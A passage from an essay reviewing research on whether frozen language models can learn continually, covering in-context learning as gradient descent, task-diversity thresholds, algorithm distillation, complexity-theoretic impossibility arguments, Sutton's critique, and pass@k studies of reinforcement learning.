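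Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it was an outer search that found the human brain without using gradients. Amodei placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning, so he was counting on training to do part of what evolution did. The obvious reply is again the scale of the search. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations, and each trial took a lifetime. It is therefore good evidence that a search can find a learner, but poor evidence that a company has the resources to run that search. On the other hand, the human genome has about three billion letters and would fit into less than a gigabyte, so the starting point for a good learner need not be enormous. Evolution also selected animals for surviving and reproducing, not for predicting what a better learner would do next, so the example is more encouraging for reinforcement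 learning than for imitation.

### What Byrnes does not claim

Byrnes asks readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't possibly scale to superintelligence. He believes that today's leading models get most of their ability from imitation, but he doesn't argue for that here, and he admitted to a critic that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several claims. His doubts about language models that keep training on their own experience are, as noted earlier, a separate matter. He expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually, as an explicit algorithm with weight updates. It might well run on a neural network. His argument is therefore about whether frozen weights are enough, and a deep-learning researcher could accept every step of it.

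Even if imitation fails to produce a learner, frozen models might still transform a field. A critic pointed out that AI research already has well-developed concepts that pretraining covers, and that plenty of its work calls for few new ones. A model might automate most of that work without being able to found a subject like linear algebra.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

Byrnes relies on judgements about what is practical. A proof would be more decisive. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers one, intended to show that no feasible method can learn human-like thinking from examples of human behaviour.

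They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw samples that each pair a situation with something a person did in it. From these, Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that acts like a person in new situations. The standard is deliberately low. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that people might show in situation *s*, a program *A* passes if

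Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε

which means that it chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would. If people might do two of eight possible things, a random choice is right 25% of the time, and the program must do a little better. The data contain no errors, a suitable program definitely exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, even one that succeeds only occasionally.

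The proof connects this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver is guaranteed that either some short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, on standard assumptions in computer science, the puzzle is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that stays manageable as the strings get longer.

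Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. A puzzle-solver could feed the method the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh strings, and repeat this several times. If the best of these programs beat chance, the perfect program must exist, and if none did, it almost certainly doesn't. Ingenia's method would then quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human thinking.

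*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof's error lies in its treatment of the data. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task as learning from samples of human behaviour, but their proof allows samples from any source that a fast program could generate. A method that learns well from people might be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case it would not help the puzzle-solver. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn from every such source, but computer scientists have known roughly that since the 1980s.

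Guerzhoy shows how large the gap is by replacing human behaviour with image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also rule out learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection on which a neural network succeeded in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about all possible problems need not hold for orderly ones, and much of human behaviour is orderly. Records of human chess, for example, contain hardly any illegal moves.

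The theorem's low standard, beating chance, makes it harder to believe as a description of real systems. A random guess at the next token, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, is almost never right, and language models do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that AI systems seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. Such tests may well find differences, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still beat chance. Success at one length of text can't contradict a theorem about how the resources needed grow with length, but it does suggest that human writing is much easier to learn from than the worst case.

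Repairing the proof would require a precise definition of human-like behaviour and a demonstration that the data are hard to learn from. Some of the data surely are, since nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret key, but failing at that would hardly count against a learner. One could argue instead that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results look random. Guerzhoy doubts this argument because people have small working memories and use pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that sees the written steps may have a much easier task. A repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, because a network whose built-in biases happen to suit human behaviour could succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like thinking can be learned from data.

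*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they assert. A surprising number rest on learnability, the claim that a network could represent an ability but that training could not find it from a feasible amount of data. Byrnes's doubts about meta-learning are of this kind, but his point about activations concerns what a frozen network can represent at all.

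Guerzhoy also makes a more general version of the evolution objection. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either their appearance was an extremely unlikely accident, or computer scientists are wrong to assume that problems of this sort have no fast solution. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that assumption, which is unproven, than to believe in the accident. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly produce a human-level speaker. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem concerns learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such samples to learn from.

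## Is learning from the prompt real learning?

Byrnes's argument depends on the premise that a network's activations can't substitute for many changes to its weights. In-context learning is a natural test of that premise. GPT-3 performed better with worked examples in its context window, so it must have made some use of them even though its weights were frozen. Researchers now know one way this can happen in small networks.

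### Gradient descent inside a frozen network

A transformer uses its context through its *attention layers*. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A large total means a good match. The layer then adds together the earlier tokens' values, with better matches counting for more. Standard attention first uses a function named softmax to convert the match scores into shares that add up to 1. *Linear attention* skips that conversion:

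output = Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ · query)

where the dot stands for multiplying entries and adding up.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that one layer of linear attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. For example, each input might be a pair of numbers, (x₁, x₂), and the right answer w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are unknown. The context gives the answers 2 for (1, 0) and 3 for (0, 1), and the network has to answer for (1, 1).

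An ordinary learner could start with both weights at zero and take half the sum of the squared errors as its loss. A step of gradient descent is then

new w = old w + η × Σ (yᵢ − predictionᵢ) × xᵢ

With zero weights, both predictions are 0, so the errors are 2 and 3. With a step size η of 1, the weights become 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), and the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 + 3 = 5. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so in their version the step size would have to be 2.)

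Now let the attention layer use each example's input as its key, each example's answer as its value, and the new input as the query. The output is

2 × [(1, 0) · (1, 1)] + 3 × [(0, 1) · (1, 1)] = 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5

The two calculations agree because they do the same sums in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into weights and then applies the weights to the new input, while attention applies each example to the new input and then combines the results. The learned weights (2, 3) never appear in the network, but it produces the same answer as if it had used them.

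One step was enough here because the two inputs are at right angles and have length 1. If the examples had been (1, 0) with answer 2 and (1, 1) with answer 5, which fit the same rule, the step would have overshot to (7, 5), and the learner would have needed several smaller steps. More layers can provide these steps, one per layer. Each layer can subtract from every example's answer the part its step has accounted for, leaving the remaining error for the next layer.

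The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on an endless supply of new regression tasks, each with ten examples. Its loss was the same as that of one step of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the ones in the proof. On inputs larger than any in training, it performed exactly like gradient descent, even where gradient descent did badly. Five-layer networks beat five steps of plain gradient descent and almost perfectly matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. So ordinary training can put a learning rule into fixed weights, and that rule can be a little better than plain gradient descent.

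### From small networks to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, because they had studied only small networks and simple regression. When they restored softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer, the networks still learned well but resembled gradient descent less. When each input and its answer arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network performed one step of gradient descent instead of two, apparently because it used its first layer to join each answer to its input.

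Later work covers standard attention too. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) shows that the output of one softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a linear model trained on transformed versions of the inputs. In a transformer, each attention layer feeds a small ordinary network. Dherin, Munn and colleagues prove in *Learning without training* (2025) that removing the context and making a certain small change to that network's weights gives exactly the same output as reading the context.

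Adding context to a prompt can have the same effect as changing a network's weights, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight is 3. Without the context, attention passes it the number 2, and the product is 6. With the context, attention passes it 4, and the product is 12. A weight of 6 would have given 12 without the context. Prompting and changing weights are therefore more alike than they sound, but the equivalence holds for every context, including a useless or misleading one, so it can't show that the change was an improvement. The matching weight also depends on the number attention would have passed on without the context, which varies with the question, so a developer could not in general save one altered network and use it for all later questions.

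In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes cites von Oswald and colleagues in support of his view, because they show a frozen network imitating a small number of weight updates. His reading is fair, since the network imitates only about one update per layer. But the experiments also rule out the stronger sceptical claim that a frozen network can only retrieve what its training put there. It is less certain how much of this applies to language models, because, as Akyürek, Wang and colleagues note, these simplified problems differ in some ways from the in-context learning of models trained on large bodies of text.

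### Where recall ends and learning begins

Given three English words with their French translations, a language model will translate a fourth. But if it was trained on thousands of translations, it needs the examples only to recognise what the user wants. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed in-context learning mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* and concluded that, in their setting, it is more about identifying a task than about learning it. Brown and colleagues left this question open in their footnote. Settling it requires controlling what the network has been trained on, so the best experiments train small networks from scratch.

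Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, started from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made new tasks by mixing the pixels of every image in one random way and shuffling the ten labels, so that "7" might become "3". A transformer read up to 99 scrambled images with their labels and then had to label another. Its behaviour depended on how many different scrambles it had met in training:

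- With few tasks, it memorised them. It did well from the first image and gained nothing from the examples.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which of its training tasks it was facing, and improved only on those.
- With at least 2¹³, or 8,192, tasks, it improved with examples on scrambles it had never met, and even on different kinds of picture.

After training only on scrambled digits, the frozen network was shown 99 labelled pictures of clothes and labelled new ones with 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. With Japanese characters it reached 53%. A network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples, with a weight update after each, reached 51% on clothes and 38% on the characters. But the frozen network reached only 19% on colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and 15% on photographs of house numbers. It had acquired a fairly general way to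 learn from labelled examples, which needed less data than gradient descent but worked poorly on hard images.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured the change from recall to learning more exactly. They returned to linear rules, this time with eight weights and up to sixteen noisy examples, and drew all the training problems from a fixed list of rules. In this set-up, one can calculate how a perfect recaller and a perfect learner would answer. The recaller averages only the rules on the list, according to how well each fits the examples, while the learner considers every possible rule, using a standard method called ridge regression.

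A case with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the list contains only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 5", but the true rule is "multiply by 2", and the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. For an input of 10, the correct output is 20. The recaller outputs 10, because multiplying by 1 fits the examples far better than multiplying by 5. The learner, allowing for the amount of noise in the experiment, estimates a weight of about 1.9 and outputs 19.

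With up to about 64 rules on the list, the trained transformers behaved like the recaller and failed on new rules. As the list grew, they behaved more like the learner, and they crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, training on more examples of the same rules made them more like the recaller and worse at new rules, so more data alone did not make up for a lack of variety. Above it, more examples of the same rules made them more like the learner.

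The recaller is by definition the best possible predictor on the training problems, so recall would have given a network above the threshold a lower training loss, yet the network learned a general method instead. This counts against the idea that a system trained to match its data can learn only the contents of that data. The bias toward simple patterns that Goldblum and colleagues found in neural networks may be part of the reason, since a list of 32,768 rules takes 262,144 numbers to write down and ridge regression takes one line. Raventós and colleagues also found that the threshold grew only roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each rule, from about 2¹⁴ rules with eight weights to 2¹⁶ with thirty-two, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially. Making a small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, presumably because it could memorise more.

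Every rule in this experiment was a weighted sum, and the new rules differed only in their weights. The unfamiliar pictures in the digits experiment were less like the training data, but the task was always to sort inputs into ten classes. Both experiments showed learning within a family of problems, whereas a person who starts studying plant diseases or category theory also has to handle problems of a new form.

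It is also unclear where a language model stands relative to such a threshold because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide internet text into tasks and count them. They think their results may mean that models can solve many language tasks quite unlike their training text. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) offers some support. It searched real training text for places where the same pattern recurs within one context window. Each pattern works like a small task with examples, and a wide variety of them proved crucial for in-context learning. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) proposes a similar comparison with a perfect learner for tasks richer than regression, using a set of programs small enough to list in full.

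### Copying a learner from its records

The experiments so far gave the network its examples. A reinforcement learner has to find its own by trying actions and seeing which bring rewards. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to transfer this ability to a frozen transformer by imitation. They ran a reinforcement learning program on many versions of a task, recorded every move from its first mistakes to expert play, and trained a transformer to predict the next move from the record so far. Then they froze the transformer's weights, put it into new versions of the task, and let its own moves and rewards fill its context window.

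In one task, Dark Room, the player moves around a nine-by-nine grid and receives a reward at one invisible square. The player always starts in the centre and has 20 moves before the game restarts, with the reward in the same place. A harder version hides a key and a door, which can be placed in 6,561 ways. Fewer than 2,000 of these appeared in training. Another task is a maze that the player sees as images. The teacher for the maze was a deep Q network, so the experiment comes close to Byrnes's thought experiment about Breakout.

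The transformer started badly but improved from game to game until it played nearly perfectly in the two grid tasks. It needed far fewer games than its teacher, although the teacher finished slightly ahead. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. Laskin and colleagues concluded that they had turned an algorithm that learns by updating weights into a more data-efficient one that learns from context.

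*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much simpler explanation. The 81 versions of Dark Room differ only in where the reward is, so a player could do very well with the rule "if an earlier game in the window ended with a reward, go back to that place, and otherwise wander about". The post predicts that the transformer learned roughly this rule, plus a tendency to play badly when the games in its window look like a beginner's. This explanation fits the failure after expert-only training, because experts always reach the reward and their records never show what to do after missing it. It also fits Laskin and colleagues' finding that a window of two to four games was enough for a nearly optimal result.

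Byrnes agrees with this criticism. Real reinforcement learners discover strategies nobody has shown them, so the student should at some point outplay everything in its teacher's records. Laskin and colleagues recorded their teachers until the teachers stopped improving, so the records already contained excellent play and the experiment couldn't show whether the student could surpass them. Byrnes suggests cutting the records off while the teacher is still mediocre and checking whether the student keeps improving past that level, as the teacher would have. He says the later papers he has read don't report this either. In his view, none of the four learning curves at the start of *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) shows the student doing better than it had seen its teacher do.

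He also thinks the student's speed proves little. If you watch a friend take twenty attempts to beat the last opponent in a video game, you may manage it in two, but you have only learned how to beat that opponent. The speed also has a more technical cause. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth game from the teacher's record, so the student imitated a teacher that seemed to improve ten times as fast.

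The paper's result on a row of ten slot machines is harder to dismiss. The good machines were nearly always odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test, yet the transformer still found them almost as well as its teacher did. It must have learned some rule for exploring and following rewards, because a habit of choosing the usual machines would have failed. But such a rule requires little memory, as was the case with the small recurrent network that Byrnes's critic trained. Byrnes is right that nobody in this work had shown a student continuing to discover new strategies over a long period. His proposed test is easy enough to run that its absence from the papers he read is a reason for doubt, though not evidence that a student would fail.

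### Learning not to forget

Learning over years also requires keeping old skills while adding new ones. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) found that in-context learners can forget old skills just as networks that change their weights can, which they call in-context catastrophic forgetting. When in-context learners learn one image-sorting task from their context and then a second, they forget the first unless they have been trained to retain it.

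They argue that a network usually forgets earlier tasks because its learning rule optimizes only for the current task, not because it lacks capacity. A network that forgets task A while learning task B can typically do both if it trains on them together. They therefore used gradient descent to search for a better rule.

Their network contains a table of numbers that it rewrites as it reads. At every step, the network itself produces a key, a target and a learning rate, and changes the table by

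change = rate × (target − current answer) × key

which has the same form as the gradient step in the worked example, except that the network also chooses what to learn and how fast. In training, it read examples of task A and then of task B, and its loss counted errors on A after the first part and on both tasks at the end. Gradient descent adjusted the table's starting values to reduce that loss. Afterwards the starting values stayed fixed, and all further learning came from the network's own changes to the table.

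The learned rule beat both hand-designed rules and earlier meta-learned ones on a standard test in which the digits arrive a few at a time and the learner may not store old examples. On harder image collections, it compared poorly with methods that start from large pretrained models. This small success bears on Byrnes's claim that meta-learning can't supply continual learning, because gradient descent did find a continual-learning rule in a space far larger than the 100 bits he mentions. His worry about how much training this takes remains, since the training sequences covered only a handful of tasks, and a rule for learning over years might need comparably long ones.

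The design also makes the distinction between frozen and changing weights less clear. One could describe the table as weights that change in use or as activations that work like weights, and the mathematics would be the same. The same is true of linear attention. If activations can serve as weights, then the premise that activations can't do what weight changes do can't be true of every architecture, and must be a claim about how standard transformers use their activations.

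### A large test on language models

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) examines whether four language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) learn from examples in the prompt, using a definition of learning from computational learning theory. After seeing examples from one source, a learner must have a high probability of making few errors, both on new cases from that source and on cases of the same task from any other source. By this definition, a learner that classifies short strings correctly but fails on long ones has not learned the task.

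The definition doesn't specify how a learner must work, so de Wynter accepts that in-context learning is mathematically a kind of learning and tests how well it works. The nine tasks included checking a path through a maze and deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros. Small random machines generated the data, often in arbitrary symbols, so that the models would have to rely on the prompt instead of their general knowledge. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, with or without instructions and written reasoning. To expose memorised answers, de Wynter gave 5% of the cases the wrong label, so a model that had learned a task would score 95%. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

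For five of the yes-or-no tasks, de Wynter also trained conventional programs such as decision trees. The table gives the accuracy of the best kind of prompt, averaged over the models that completed the task:

| Task | Prompted models | Best conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 95% |
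| Check a series of additions to and removals from a pile | 73% | 72% |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |

More examples generally helped, and average scores were usually highest with 50 or 100, many more than people often assume are enough. With that many examples, the models did almost as well when random words replaced the instructions, so they got most of their information about the task from the examples.

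The learning broke down in three ways. First, results differed widely between similar tasks. The models almost solved pattern-finding but reached only 63% at judging complete routes through a maze, although the same simple type of machine can do both. Second, when the models had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, they got 16% right, and more examples made almost no difference. Third, accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples in the prompt. The drop was steepest when the prompt asked for written reasoning, although that kind of prompt gave the best result on four tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real but not robust, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt and rely too much on accidental ones.

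Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The conventional programs trained on 2,000 examples, twenty times as many as the longest prompt contained. They also got worse on unfamiliar cases in every task except the one about zeros, so by this strict definition ordinary machine learning mostly fails too. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and with two examples and no instructions the average on several yes-or-no tasks was around 20%, far below chance. That is a failure of performance in Firestone's sense, and it is little evidence of whether the model had found the rule. No people took the test, so we don't know how they would have done with 100 strings of odd symbols and no time to work on paper.

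The models tested are also old. De Wynter left out models trained to produce a long chain of thought, and expects them to do better but remain brittle and inconsistent. The study is good evidence that the models of 2024 often learned a rule from a prompt less well than their fluency would suggest, but it doesn't show how well the models of December 2026 learn one.

### Storage and computation

A frozen model might be unable to keep learning for years because its context can't hold enough. Memory seems to be the limit for some small networks. Kirsch and colleagues found that what their networks could learn in context depended more on how much memory was available for the next prediction than on the number of weights. A recurrent network, whose running memory is one short list of numbers, reached 25% on scrambled digits, compared with 74% for the transformer.

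For a large language model, we can compare the two kinds of storage directly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024 with its weights and dimensions open to the public, has 80 layers. For every token in its context, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, and each of these is a list of 128 numbers. One token therefore takes up

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 = 163,840 numbers

The full window of 131,072 tokens holds about 21 billion numbers, which take up 43 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model has about 70 billion weights, which take up 141 gigabytes. A full context is almost a third the size of the weights, and it would be larger than them beyond about 430,000 tokens. A model of the same dimensions with a window of a million tokens would hold 164 billion numbers in its context, more than twice as many as in its weights. The million weights of a small game-playing network would take up the space of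 about six tokens.

These figures overstate how much information the context can give the model. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and the whole window carries at most 280 kilobytes, about as much as a short book. The frozen network computes the 43 gigabytes from those 280 kilobytes. But the weights of a deep Q network are also just the result of a computation on the games it has played. A learner's stored numbers are valuable because of the computation that produced them, and in that respect a large store of activations could be as useful as a large store of weights.

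So storage doesn't obviously stop a frozen model from learning material that fits in its window. The tighter limit is on the computation that fills that storage and uses it. Llama's 80 layers allow about 80 sequential steps per token, if von Oswald and colleagues' one step per layer is a fair guide, and any longer calculation has to pass through the tokens the model writes. Whether that is enough depends on how many steps the learning takes. Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on scrambled digits and then froze it. In a single pass over 99 pictures of clothes, it learned more about them than gradient descent did from the same number of pictures with an update after each. It could do this in one pass because it had already trained on thousands of tasks of the same form. None of these experiments tested whether training on human text prepares a model in the same way for a field that the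 text leaves out.

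## Does reinforcement learning supply what imitation lacks?

AlphaZero became an expert at chess and Go without any human games to copy. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, so defenders of deep learning often reply that it is out of date to call these models imitators. Whether they are right depends on what this training adds to a model that has already learned by imitation.

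### Training on answers that a program can check

The usual reinforcement learning method needs tasks with an automatic checker. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model writes several answers to a question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then adjusts the weights to favour the correct answers, and the cycle repeats with another question.

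A widely used version called GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes every token of a correct answer more likely, including those in any mistake the model recovered from. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

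AlphaZero started from random weights and learned from winning and losing games against itself. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, and the rules of the game determined who had won, so nobody had to devise new exercises for it.

A language model with random weights would almost never write a correct answer. An empty Go board has 361 places for a stone, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different twenty-token answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that pretraining solves this problem, because a model that imitates people gets some answers right, and training can reinforce those. They suspect that pretraining also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Answers far from what the model learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training tends to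 keep the model close to where it began.

People also choose the language model's exercises, and its training stops before it goes into use. AlphaZero's training stopped too, but it then played the same games it had practised. A language model trains on exercises with known answers, then has to work in offices and with customers that nobody described to it.

### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end, even with this kind of training. He explained why to Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*.

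Sutton objects that a language model learns what people say about the world, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens in it. A model that has read a million recipes can predict what a cook would write about ovens. A cook who expects her loaf to be done in forty minutes, but finds the left side burnt, changes her mind about her own oven. She had a goal, and she could see from the loaf that she was wrong. Sutton says that next-token prediction has neither a goal nor this kind of ground truth: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

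Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often abandons a failing approach and tries another. Sutton insisted that models make no changes in response to what happens. Sutton's claim is true of the weights, but it is too strong as a general claim, given the experiments on in-context learning.

Sutton's complaint about goals applies better to pretraining than to a model of 2026. When Patel mentioned that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because one can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation alone but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

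They also disagreed about how children learn. In Sutton's view, infants wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy, and he said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that no one could reason it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to trial and error. But copying seems to matter a great deal for general learning. Squirrels also learn all their lives, but only people master subjects such as genetics, largely because they can learn what others have found out.

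Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also argue that no amount of training in advance could be enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their *big world hypothesis* as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning its peculiarities, such as what one client likes rather than what the average client likes. This is a good argument against a system that relies only on what it learned in training. It is weaker against a model that can learn such details from its context window, unless the job also demands new concepts.

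In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton wrote that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and the lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of* gives a timeline of five to ten years for that goal.

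Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises a talk in which Sutton outlined a design called OaK. Every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system tunes as it learns. Sutton and Javed think the ideas behind their continual backpropagation algorithm can solve catastrophic forgetting. An OaK agent would also set its own sub-problems instead of having people choose them. According to 胡's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026), Sutton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that nobody can build OaK yet and that general intelligence may take five, ten or even twenty years.

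### Imitation as a starting point

A week after the interview, Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and experience work well together. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, began by learning from human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero later did better without them. Patel thinks it makes little difference whether a language model has a model of the world or only a model of people, as long as it helps the system start learning from real results. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop heating it because we want to serve it cold.

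In the interview, Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but said that in practice researchers become locked into it and lose to those whose methods make better use of growing computing power. That is a prediction about which research programme will win, and it could come true even if language models became general learners first. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, is taking Sutton's approach. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a "superlearner" with no pretraining, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors.

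Patel concedes that current reinforcement learning extracts very little from experience. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive about one bit of information. A right-or-wrong verdict can provide at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average verdict provides only 0.08 bits. The cook learns much more from her loaf because she can see where it burnt and how badly.

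### New ability or better aim?

If a model has to produce a correct answer before training can reward it, then perhaps training only makes the model do more often what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. They estimate it by drawing *n* answers, counting the *c* correct ones, and calculating

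pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of them, and 56 of these contain no correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%, although a single attempt succeeds only 20% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it might solve the first problem in 90% of its attempts and never solve the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) would rise from 10% to 45%. But with fifty attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the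 first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | One attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
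| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, in at least one of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable but did not give them new ways to reason.

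A model given many attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one valid solution. The results were similar for programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

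The evidence that training does little to widen the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrows that range. Three of the six training algorithms compared on the 821 new problems matched or slightly beat the base model when given 256 attempts per problem. Some of the narrowing may come from rewarding each attempt separately. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports larger gains from rewarding a group of attempts if any of them succeeds, both on the kind of task used in training and on others.

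Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to copy the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its own base model however many attempts each was given. This is their most awkward result for defenders of reinforcement learning, because in these experiments a model acquired new abilities by imitating a teacher and not by trial and error.

Their longest run in the table was only 450 steps, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. They also suspected that the tasks were partly responsible, because the model answered once and never saw the consequences. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that act over many turns, on tasks such as crossing a frozen lake. After reinforcement learning, these models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. The result held for three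 training algorithms and several small models. It is the best direct evidence against a general ceiling.

Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities on long tasks by making each step more reliable. A model that gets each of thirty steps right half the time completes the whole task about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the task about once in five attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it would almost never have finished the task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving solvable sub-tasks lets training build chains of reasoning that were absent before.

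### Combining skills the model already has

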